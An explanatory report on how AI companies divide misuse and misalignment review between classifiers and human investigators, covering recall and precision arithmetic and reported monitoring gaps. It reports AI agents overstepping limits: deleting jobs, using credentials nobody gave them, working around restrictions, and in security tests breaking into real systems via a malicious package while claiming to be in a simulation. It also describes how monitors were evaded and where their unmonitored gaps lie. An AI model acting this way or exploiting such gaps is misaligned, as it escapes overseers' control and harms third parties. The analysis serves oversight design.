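# Dividing the work between automated classifiers and human investigators in AI misuse detection

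## How AI companies divide review between classifiers and people

AI companies monitor their systems for misuse and misalignment. *Misuse* is when a person uses an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose, such as fraud, hacking or planning violence. *Misalignment* is when the AI itself behaves in a way that its developers or users don't intend. This includes behaviour without malice, such as a coding assistant deleting a colleague's work while clearing up its own.

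People can read only a small fraction of the material, so the companies use classifiers to screen it first. A *classifier* is an automated system that scores a conversation, or a log of an AI's actions, for signs of harm. It may be a small filter that recognises one sort of content, or a full language model that follows written instructions. If the score is high enough, the classifier *flags* the case as possibly harmful, and people review some of the flagged cases.

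Human review involves two different jobs. A *reviewer* decides whether individual flagged cases, usually taken from a queue, break the rules. This requires a good grasp of policy and consistent judgment. An *investigator* pieces together evidence from many conversations, accounts and outside sources, and much of this work concerns material that no classifier has flagged.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both described how they divide review between classifiers and people. Both give scanning rates and flag counts for the monitoring of their own AI agents, and Anthropic also gives the number of logs that people read in a week. But for the review of customers' conversations, they mostly describe procedures and count outcomes, and they publish little about the human reviewers.

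### From a conversation to a ban or a police report

Automated systems score ChatGPT conversations first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a question in steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. People can also report a conversation to the company. Human review comes next, but OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content" to decide what to do, so a flag does not guarantee that a person will look at the conversation.

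OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, describes specialised pipelines that send conversations involving threats to other people to "a small team" trained in the usage policies and authorised to ban accounts. If these reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At that time it did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases, and the referral criteria were flexible enough to cover a user who never spells out the target, means and timing. In the imagined case, the classifier would therefore pass the conversation to human reviewers, who would judge whether a colleague's routine and a question about weapons add up to a credible plan.

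Referring a user to law enforcement is OpenAI's most severe response. It can also warn a user, restrict or close the account, stop the user from sharing content, or remove posts from its forum. It chooses based on the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. A successful appeal also shows the company that its process went wrong on a harmless case, but it gets no such signal about a harmful case it missed unless the harm becomes public. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Plaintiffs in lawsuits covered by Mother Jones (2026) accuse OpenAI of deciding not to give a warning before a mass shooting.

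OpenAI reports images of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse whose staff review the reports and send them to the police, according to OpenAI's child safety report for the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of offenders is smaller, because one user or one image can lead to several reports. Much of the human judgement is therefore left to the clearinghouse and the police. This works when a file matches a known image or plainly shows a crime, but it would not work for a written threat that may be a joke, a short story or a plan.

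Investigators start from a wider set of leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that picks up suspicious activity from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. The team then works out what the person was doing, how they did it and, where the evidence allows, who they are. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares them with governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public. When an investigator finds a new method of fraud by hand, that finding can help the company detect later cases automatically.

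A case from August 2026 shows why reviewing conversations one at a time would not be enough. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's staff began by looking into some AI-generated social media posts, which led them to a self-described expert community based in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. The people behind it had tried to hide that they were working from Russia. OpenAI banned the cluster of accounts. A request to write a post promoting a think tank would look harmless to almost any reviewer or classifier. The deception became visible only when someone compared the accounts, the website and the origin of the texts.

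Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days because the steps of a hacking campaign can each look innocent, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of a document the company published that month. Anthropic had seen intruders use a stolen account or access key against the customer who owned it, and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. Neither a classifier nor an investigator could make that comparison without stored records.

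Some classifiers act with no person involved, since human review is too slow for a request that is dangerous within seconds. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models run behind classifiers that block prohibited hacking requests in real time. A person may study the flags after the requests have been refused.

Reviewers depend on classifiers to flag conversations, so they can miss misuse if the classifiers stop running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the traffic of outside contractors who rate the model's answers, a group of roughly 50,000 people according to ai.rud.is. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what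 they would have flagged. Nothing reached review, and nobody noticed for eleven months, because reviewers could not tell from an empty queue whether there was no misuse or no classifier running. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

Companies can also miss a kind of harm because nobody has built a detector for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2025, describes the period when long conversations with ChatGPT were feeding some users' delusions. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress,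 and it did not see the scale of the problem.

### Team sizes and backlogs

The number of people who do this work is largely unknown. OpenAI says it has a "small team" for threats of violence but doesn't give its size. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Neither source reports how long a flagged conversation waits for review.

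The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report each year on their moderation, including the automated tools and staff they use. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and three smaller services. In it, OpenAI states that it combines automated tools with human intervention, and that human oversight is meant to limit mistaken or disproportionate outcomes. The letter explains how to read the response times in the accompanying data files, where a median of "0 hours" means anything up to half an hour. It does not include the number of human reviewers or how often they find mistakes, though OpenAI publishes its data separately, in standard templates.

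User reports also provide some evidence about review capacity. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The lack of responses is consistent with a review team that has too much to read, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI promises to tell people who report content about enforcement only "as appropriate", and someone may have read a report without answering it.

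*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes people whom OpenAI pays to read chats to improve its models, not to review misuse. Counting them as misuse reviewers would make the review effort look far bigger than the evidence supports.

The best-documented backlog arose in Anthropic's model training. The company trains its models partly in *environments*, which are automated tasks with a score attached. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to settle each flag. By spring 2026 Anthropic was building environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults appeared faster than its staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments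 in use and put them back only after repair. The automated checks had kept producing flags, but Anthropic had too few people to deal with them. It caught up by stopping the inflow of new training tasks, which a company cannot easily do with customer activity.

### Monitoring AI agents inside the companies

Misalignment cases begin inside AI companies, where staff hand much of their coding and research to *agents*, models that carry out a task on their own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Each run leaves a log of what the agent received, what it did and, usually, the reasoning it wrote along the way. These cases involve no malicious user to ban, so the reader of a log checks whether the agent did something its user would not have wanted.

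In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents. One of its strongest models, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the whole log, including the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. IT Brief UK reported that the system monitored tens of millions of logs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's own testers had deliberately provoked the behaviour. These conversations went to two human teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as sustained scheming by a model.

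So people saw fewer than one log in 10,000. The 1,000 alerts averaged about 50 a week over five months, which a small group can read carefully.

It is harder to say whether those were the right logs. OpenAI's main evidence is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had. This is a useful check, but employees report only what they notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong folder or says outright that it is going around a restriction. Quiet misbehaviour would be missing from their reports and possibly from the monitor's flags too, so the comparison shows only that the monitor does at least as well as attentive employees.

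In September 2026, Business Standard reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that OpenAI employees had written in emails that they feared the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. This does not contradict the March coverage figure, which was about coding traffic, but it limits what that figure can support. A company can scan nearly all of its engineers' coding sessions and still monitor test runs much less closely.

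Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026 with the model Claude Mythos Preview, sets out which parts of most staff members' AI use pass through a monitor. Anthropic used two monitors, both versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. One scored only what the agent wrote, while the other also scored the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor scores | Share scanned |
|---|---|---|
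| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges in which the agent takes an action, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an extra sample | Prompt and output | 0.02% |
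| Anything the output-only monitor has flagged | Prompt and output | All |

Sampling 25% of actions gives broader coverage than the figure suggests. Most logs contain many actions, so the monitor will check at least part of most logs from the common agent software.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to repair a failing job on a computing cluster, and Claude gets stuck and uses a password that nobody gave it. The output-only monitor scores Claude's reasoning and flags it, as it does 1.2% of the traffic it scans. The exchange then goes to the monitor that also has the prompt, which flags about 1% of what it scores. Next, Anthropic's automated *second-stage filter* removes common kinds of false alarm and drops 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-output monitor before a person sees them. Software condenses the remaining flags into layered summaries and puts the most worrying first. Around 30 summaries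 a week reach a researcher by this route. Across the whole pipeline, researchers read on the order of 50 logs a week.

If one of them finds the stolen password alarming, the case goes onto the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort it deserves. A major problem may get a task force, while a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm may get very little attention. An investigation can lead Anthropic to undo the damage, search for similar actions elsewhere, patch the security hole or the monitor, and change how it trains later models. People do most of this work, partly by talking in person. Anthropic had not measured how good these investigations were, and expected them to catch blatant misalignment more reliably than subtle cases without clear evidence.

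The filter can discard correct flags, and Anthropic gives an example. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster by mistake. The first automated stage flagged both exchanges, but the second, also automated, did not pass either one to the researchers, probably because Anthropic had set it to look for more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The company would have liked to see both exchanges.

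According to a summary by ai.rud.is, by August Anthropic had moved the prompt-and-output monitor to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but sampling rates were about the same as in April. Researchers were still reading about 50 logs a week. Because that number held steady for four months, it seems to reflect how much time the researchers have, and is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave.

The August disclosures also show that much activity lay outside the pipeline. An agent working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out when they saw that the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to check. During the summer, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems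 in security tests run by outside parties. In its statement at the end of August, it conceded that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic then extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. For test environments, it built a classifier that works in real time. When a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who then finds out whether the classifier was right. In the weekly review, by contrast, a person decides what a flag means before the company acts against anyone. The company can tolerate a false alarm in a test environment because it interrupts only one test, but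 suspending a paying customer on the same evidence would be more serious.

Wider scanning produces more flags. Unless Anthropic adds human reviewers at the same pace, its filters will have to discard a larger share of the flags.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful before filtering. Calculating any one of these from the other two also requires the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags.

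Imagine 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate is one in 100,000. A classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of the 100. If its false alarm rate is 0.1%, which sounds excellent, it also flags about 10,000 of the harmless conversations. Reviewers receive 10,095 flagged cases, and more than 99 in every 100 are false alarms. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

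With these numbers the answer is 0.9%.

Adding a second-stage filter that drops 95% of the flags but keeps four in five of the harmful ones would leave about 505 cases, 76 of them harmful. Anthropic gives the 95% figure for its own filter, and the four-in-five figure matches a very small test in which the company inserted five known cases into a day's traffic.

| Stage | Cases left | Harmful cases among them | Harmful share | Recall so far |
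|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% | 100% |
| After the classifier | 10,095 | 95 | 0.9% | 95% |
| After the second-stage filter | 505 | 76 | 15% | 76% |

The filter appeals to companies because it greatly reduces the time spent on review. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each case, the 10,095 flags take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person, while the 505 left after filtering take about 42 hours. Roughly one in seven of the cases reviewed is then harmful, instead of one in 106. However, the filter discards 19 harmful conversations that the classifier had found. Together with the five that the classifier missed, 24 harmful conversations never reach a reviewer.

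Test results can mislead because precision depends heavily on the base rate. The same classifier can have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful, but 8.7% on live traffic with 1,000 harmful conversations in 10 million. If only ten of those 10 million are harmful, its precision falls below 0.1%.

When harm is this rare, reviewers' workload depends mainly on the false alarm rate. Raising the first classifier's recall from 95% to 100% would raise its precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving its false alarms would nearly double its precision. Catching more harm often means raising more false alarms. When Anthropic replaced its prompt-and-output monitor with one that reasons before it scores, the share of artificial logs of dangerous or scheming behaviour that it flagged rose from 92% to 100%. The share of ordinary internal traffic that it flagged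 roughly tripled, from 0.3% to 1%, though some of that second increase may reflect a change in how staff were using the model.

A company can estimate precision by having people review the flagged cases in its queue and count how many were harmful. To estimate recall, people also have to look outside the queue, because the harmful cases it missed are among the 9,989,905 conversations that the classifier did not flag and the 9,590 that the filter dropped.

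## Choosing which cases go to a person

A company that can pay for 500 human reviews a week has to pick 500 cases out of millions. The simplest method is to sort the flagged cases by score and start at the top. If a higher score means a higher chance of harm, reviewers will confirm more harmful cases per hour this way than in any other order. But they will spend much of that time on cases the classifier had already got right, and they will never reach a harmful case with a low score.

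Alternatively, the company can have the classifier handle the clear cases at both ends of the scale and send the *uncertain middle band* to human reviewers. For example, the classifier would block a request for a ready-made phishing page and allow one for a bread recipe, while a reviewer would assess a request for a ransom note that may be for a novel.

Both methods select cases by the likelihood of harm and ignore its severity. A company that ranks cases by severity puts a 2% chance of a planned shooting ahead of a 60% chance of a spam campaign. The drawback is that mild cases go unreviewed, which is probably what happened when Anthropic's second-stage filter discarded both of Mythos Preview's mass deletions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other mild cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real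 website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. These actions had minimal impact, so they would sit near the bottom of a queue sorted by severity alone, even though some involved US government websites and Anthropic briefed the White House about them.

A company can choose which cases go to a person by the *gravity of the action*, meaning the harm it might do by acting against the wrong person, whereas severity is the harm it might fail to stop. Under this rule, software takes the steps that are easy to undo, such as refusing one answer, and a person decides before the company closes an account or calls the police. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a division at Grow Therapy, a US company whose clients can talk to an AI coach between therapy sessions. A separate language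 model checks each message for signs of danger. If it detects a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis helplines and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

Appeals and outside tips send cases to people regardless of the classifier's score. Appeals mostly expose false alarms, but tips can also expose misuse the classifier missed. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used its models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, the flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers that block content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

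A warning from inside the company works the same way if someone passes it on. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cited OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May and that nobody had escalated it.

The remaining source is a random sample of cases that no classifier has flagged. Nearly all of them will be harmless, but people read them to find out what the other rules miss.

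Companies can combine these rules. Scult and colleagues report that clinicians at Grow Therapy review safety events first. The clinicians also review low-rated and unusually long conversations at a higher rate than others, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

### The reject option and the cost of a decision

The middle band comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should use the *reject option*, leaving a character for someone else to identify. Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of d. If the machine's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing carries an average penalty of 1 − q, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − q is greater than d. With d at 0.1, it guesses only when its best guess is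 at least 90% likely to be right. Chow showed that if the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

The simple form of the rule assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that passing a case to a person carries a fixed penalty, however well the person then does. Neither assumption suits misuse review. Missing a planned attack is far worse than wrongly suspending an account, and reviewers make mistakes too. A company can account for both by sending a case to a person when the expected loss from the better automatic decision is greater than the expected loss from the person's decision plus the cost of the review.

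Suppose that a missed harmful case costs 1,000 units, a wrongful action against a harmless user costs 50, and a review costs 5. Reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, harmful or harmless. If p is the chance that a case is harmful, the expected losses are:

- leaving the case alone: 1,000p
- acting automatically: 50(1 − p)
- sending it to a person: 0.1 × [1,000p + 50(1 − p)] + 5, which simplifies to 95p + 10

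Review is better than leaving the case alone when 1,000p is greater than 95p + 10, which means when p is above 1.1%. It is better than acting automatically when 50(1 − p) is greater than 95p + 10, which means when p is below 27.6%. People should therefore get the cases between those two figures. Other assumptions move the band:

| Reviewers' error rate | Cost of a wrongful action | Leave alone | Send to a person | Act automatically |
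|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | Below 1.1% | 1.1% to 27.6% | Above 27.6% |
| 20% | 50 | Below 1.9% | 1.9% to 14.6% | Above 14.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | Below 36% | 36% to 98% | Above 98% |

Under the first set of costs, a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful action, so the "uncertain" band, where a review is justified, is well below 50%. A review helps most at a 4.8% chance of harm, where the two automatic decisions are equally good. The cases that most need a person are therefore probably harmless. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the average flag from the first classifier had a 0.9% chance of being harmful, just too low to justify a review. After the second-stage filter, the average was 15%, well inside the band.

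By the same calculation, it makes sense to start with the highest scores if a company never lets software act alone. Its only choices are then to leave a case or review it, so every case above 1.1% deserves a review, and the benefit grows with the score. Reviewing the middle band is better only if the company is willing to automate action on the highest-scoring cases.

If reviewers are short of time, the company can assign each review a higher cost than the wages it pays. Raising that cost from 5 to 25 narrows the band to between 3.3% and 13.8%. The band also narrows when reviewers make more mistakes, as the 20% row shows, and their error rate can depend on the classifier output they see.

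The bottom row applies to grave actions, such as reporting a user to the police. Under the rule, the company leaves these cases alone even at a 20% chance of harm. The average loss from doing so is 200 units, compared with 425 for sending the case to a reviewer, because the reviewer will wrongly report one in ten harmless users. If two people review each case, the company reports a user only when both agree, and their mistakes are independent, they miss 19% of harmful cases but wrongly report only 1% of harmless users. The band where review is the best choice then widens to between 7% and 96%. In practice the gain would be smaller because their mistakes will overlap, since the same ambiguous joke can fool both reviewers.

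Each action therefore needs its own band of scores. A conversation with a 20% chance of harm may deserve a review for a possible suspension, even if one reviewer's opinion would not justify a police report. The 98% limit also requires a well *calibrated* classifier, meaning one whose scores match real frequencies, so that about one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% are harmful. To tell 97% from 99% reliably, a company would need to check hundreds or thousands of cases with scores in that range.

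*Learning to defer*, developed in part by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), builds on Chow's idea. Developers train the system on human decisions as well as correct answers, so that it learns where a person is likely to do better. For example, a classifier may be quite confident that a violent passage is a threat, even though reviewers regularly recognise such passages as fan fiction. Chow's rule would leave that case to the classifier, while a system that has learned to defer could send it to a reviewer. But the training needs human decisions on all sorts of cases, and a company whose reviewers see only the middle band has no record of how they would do on the rest.

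EU law requires companies to involve a person in some decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a reviewer merely confirm a classifier's score may therefore not satisfy the regulation. The Digital Services Act lets online platforms automate first decisions, but they must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not settle complaints by automated means alone. This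 covers complaints from users whose content a platform has removed and from people whose reports it has rejected.

### Tests of dividing cases by confidence

Researchers have tested such splits mostly outside misuse detection. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people checked factual claims, sometimes with an AI's prediction in front of them. The registered plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), called for 2,000 participants to each judge eight claims under each of several conditions. Comparing the same person across conditions let the researchers separate the effect of the information from differences in skill.

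Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI looked confident.

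Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a harder case, where the AI was better than human raters at judging whether statements were factually correct. AI assistance improved the raters' judgments, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Combining the two outperformed both the AI and the assisted raters only when the researchers used the AI's rating where it was confident and the assisted rater's where it was not. So people who are worse on average can still improve the results if they get the cases where the AI is weak. The method only works if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. *Human-AI Complementarity* also warns that the best confidence threshold and the best kind of assistance change over time, so a company has to keep reviewing them.

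The two studies seem to disagree about assistance. The fact-checking experiment found that assistance hardly mattered once the cases were split, while the DeepMind work compared ten forms of help and found that the form mattered a great deal. This may be because the fact-checkers saw only a prediction. A misuse reviewer may gain little from a score of 12% alone, but a link to the three messages that produced it could save time and prevent a mistake.

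*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a limit on combining forecasts. It considers two or more forecasters, human or machine, who each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or no. A rule is reliable if its answers are never less accurate than the worst forecaster's, whatever the mix of cases. Only rules that essentially always follow the same forecaster are reliable, so any rule that combines their forecasts will be less accurate than the worst forecaster on some mix of cases. One partial exception is to let one party decide only the "obvious" cases, but a probability close to 0 or 1 is not enough to make a case obvious in this sense. A split that worked on last year's traffic may therefore fail on this year's, so a company has to keep measuring its accuracy.

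The best trial evidence comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, and they could use the software's marks as they read. This cut the reading workload by 44%. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, put sensitivity (the medical name for recall) at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result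 met the trial's standard for showing that the AI-supported method was no worse.

MASAI is encouraging evidence for using scores to decide how much human attention a case gets. It is weaker evidence for removing people from low-scoring cases, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The researchers could also count misses by checking hospital registers two years later for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There is no comparable register of fraudsters whom a classifier overlooks.

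A different approach is to put a second AI between the classifier and the person. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tried this on a synthetic dataset of 6.4 million mobile money transactions, of which 0.129% were fraudulent. A conventional classifier scored each transaction, and an AI agent then investigated those with intermediate scores, using tools that showed the transaction's details, the reasons for its score, the connected accounts and similar past cases. On a sample balanced between fraudulent and legitimate transactions, the classifier was right 71.7% of the time and the agent 65.0%. When they disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent explanation each time.

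The result comes from simulated payments and one agent design, so it does not prove that such agents are useless, but it gives companies reason to test each added stage against the plain score before relying on it. Anthropic's second-stage filter does a similar job. The company said in April 2026 that it regularly changed the exact filters without measuring the effect on recall.

Reviewers at Grow Therapy found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending users who described panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the thresholds. They also noticed that the coach tended to side with clients in their disputes with other people. Scult and colleagues draw on 352,649 conversations, all scored by a model, but they describe a working system and have no comparison group. Several of them work for the company. Their study shows that the mixture of rules is practical at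 that scale, but not that it catches more than a simpler approach would.

### Harmful cases that never enter the queue

The main objection to score-based rules is that they all share the classifier's blind spots. A harmful conversation that scores 0.01% will not be near the top of the list or in the middle band, and lowering the threshold will hardly help.

Some blind spots come from the information a classifier uses. In a controlled test with a ring of fraudulent accounts, Sharma's basic classifier examined each transaction on its own and missed about a quarter of the ring's transactions. After Sharma added simple counts of how accounts were connected, it found them all. A reviewer checking the basic classifier's uncertain cases would have had little chance of finding the transactions it missed.

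Monitors can also miss attacks when a log is long or when someone is trying to avoid detection. In a test on 20 difficult logs, Anthropic's prompt-and-output monitor caught 87% of the attacks. Adding 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of harmless activity before the attack lowered the figure to 63%, and adding the same amount after it as well lowered it to 32%. The last test is less realistic because the monitor normally runs many times during one log. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy.

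A model's own reasoning can also mislead a classifier. In one of the security tests in which Claude reached real computer systems, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the incidents. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed this case because of this claim, though they caught the others. Anthropic's real-time blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

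A filter after the classifier can widen these gaps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calculated that by August such a filter was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Mowshowitz thought this tolerable if the losses were roughly random, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still be caught eventually. If the losses follow a pattern, however, one kind of misbehaviour could get through every time.

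Cases can also bypass classifiers, as about 133 million exchanges did during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening of contractors. Anthropic later scanned those transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attack tests, known as red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts.

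This was a sensible way to save time, but it relied on the label "red-teaming" to mark a conversation as harmless. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's requests would have been in the group that staff mostly did not read. The only check on that group was a random sample of 30 transcripts. If five of the 378 had been malicious, a sample that size would have missed all five about two times in three.

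Anthropic's search for Claude's intrusions into real systems missed an incident because it didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic began looking after similar events at OpenAI. It started with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and used AI agents to search them because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It found three incidents. But the search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

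Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from model training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. According to Anthropic, this scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider scan was better mainly because it depended less on guesses about where the problem would be. Finding all four known incidents is a useful but limited check, because the company already knew what those four looked like. The scan could still have missed an incident that left no network address in the log or that Claude misread at the second stage.

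### Reading cases at random

The usual reply to the blind-spot objection is to have people read some cases chosen without the classifier's score. Anthropic did this when it checked the models that monitor training and score its automated behaviour tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they picked at random, by searching for particular strings of text, or by other methods that did not use a model's score. They did not find many important misses, or any sign that the scoring models were deliberately covering for the model under test.

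The cost rule would never justify reviewing a random unflagged conversation. In the earlier example, such a conversation has about a one in 2 million chance of harm, so the expected loss from leaving it alone is a tiny fraction of the cost of a review. But the review also gives the company information about its classifier, which the rule leaves out.

At such low base rates, though, reading unflagged conversations at random finds very few harmful ones. Only five of the 9,989,905 unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million to expect to find one. At five minutes each, that is about 80 years of full-time work. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about one in 1,000, but there could still be close to 10,000 harmful conversations in 10 million.

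Random sampling works much better on the flags that the second-stage filter has discarded. In the example, 19 of these 9,590 flags are harmful. Reviewing a random 500 would take one person about 42 hours and have a 64% chance of including at least one of the 19. A company can therefore sample discarded flags heavily, cases just below the classifier's threshold less heavily, and everything else lightly. If it records the sampling rate for each group, it can weight the results to estimate how much harm it is missing overall. The estimate for the most lightly sampled group will be poor, and text searches or a differently built classifier may find more harm there than extra random sampling.

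Sampling also makes monitoring harder to avoid. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its monitoring left out some agent activity, and that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict which activity. Mowshowitz saw no reason for these gaps and argued that every output should have some small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks. The same applies to people, since a fraudster who discovers that reviewers never see short conversations will keep them short. Anthropic did use an automated monitor to scan an extra 0.02% of all internal traffic, though not consistently. This covers activity outside the usual channels, but a person would still have to read the logs to find misconduct that the monitor cannot recognise.

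Reading randomly chosen conversations intrudes on customers' privacy, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with internal agent logs. Nearly everyone in the sample has done nothing suspicious, and some will have written about their health, marriage or employer. A company can remove names and limit who has access, but using random samples to measure how much misuse it misses still means that strangers read innocent people's messages.

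Reviewers would also need to sample whole accounts, or groups of linked accounts, instead of single requests to have any chance of recognising something like the Russian influence campaign. They would then need to give an investigator time to look at what the users did with the text.

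## Whether the cases left to people are harder

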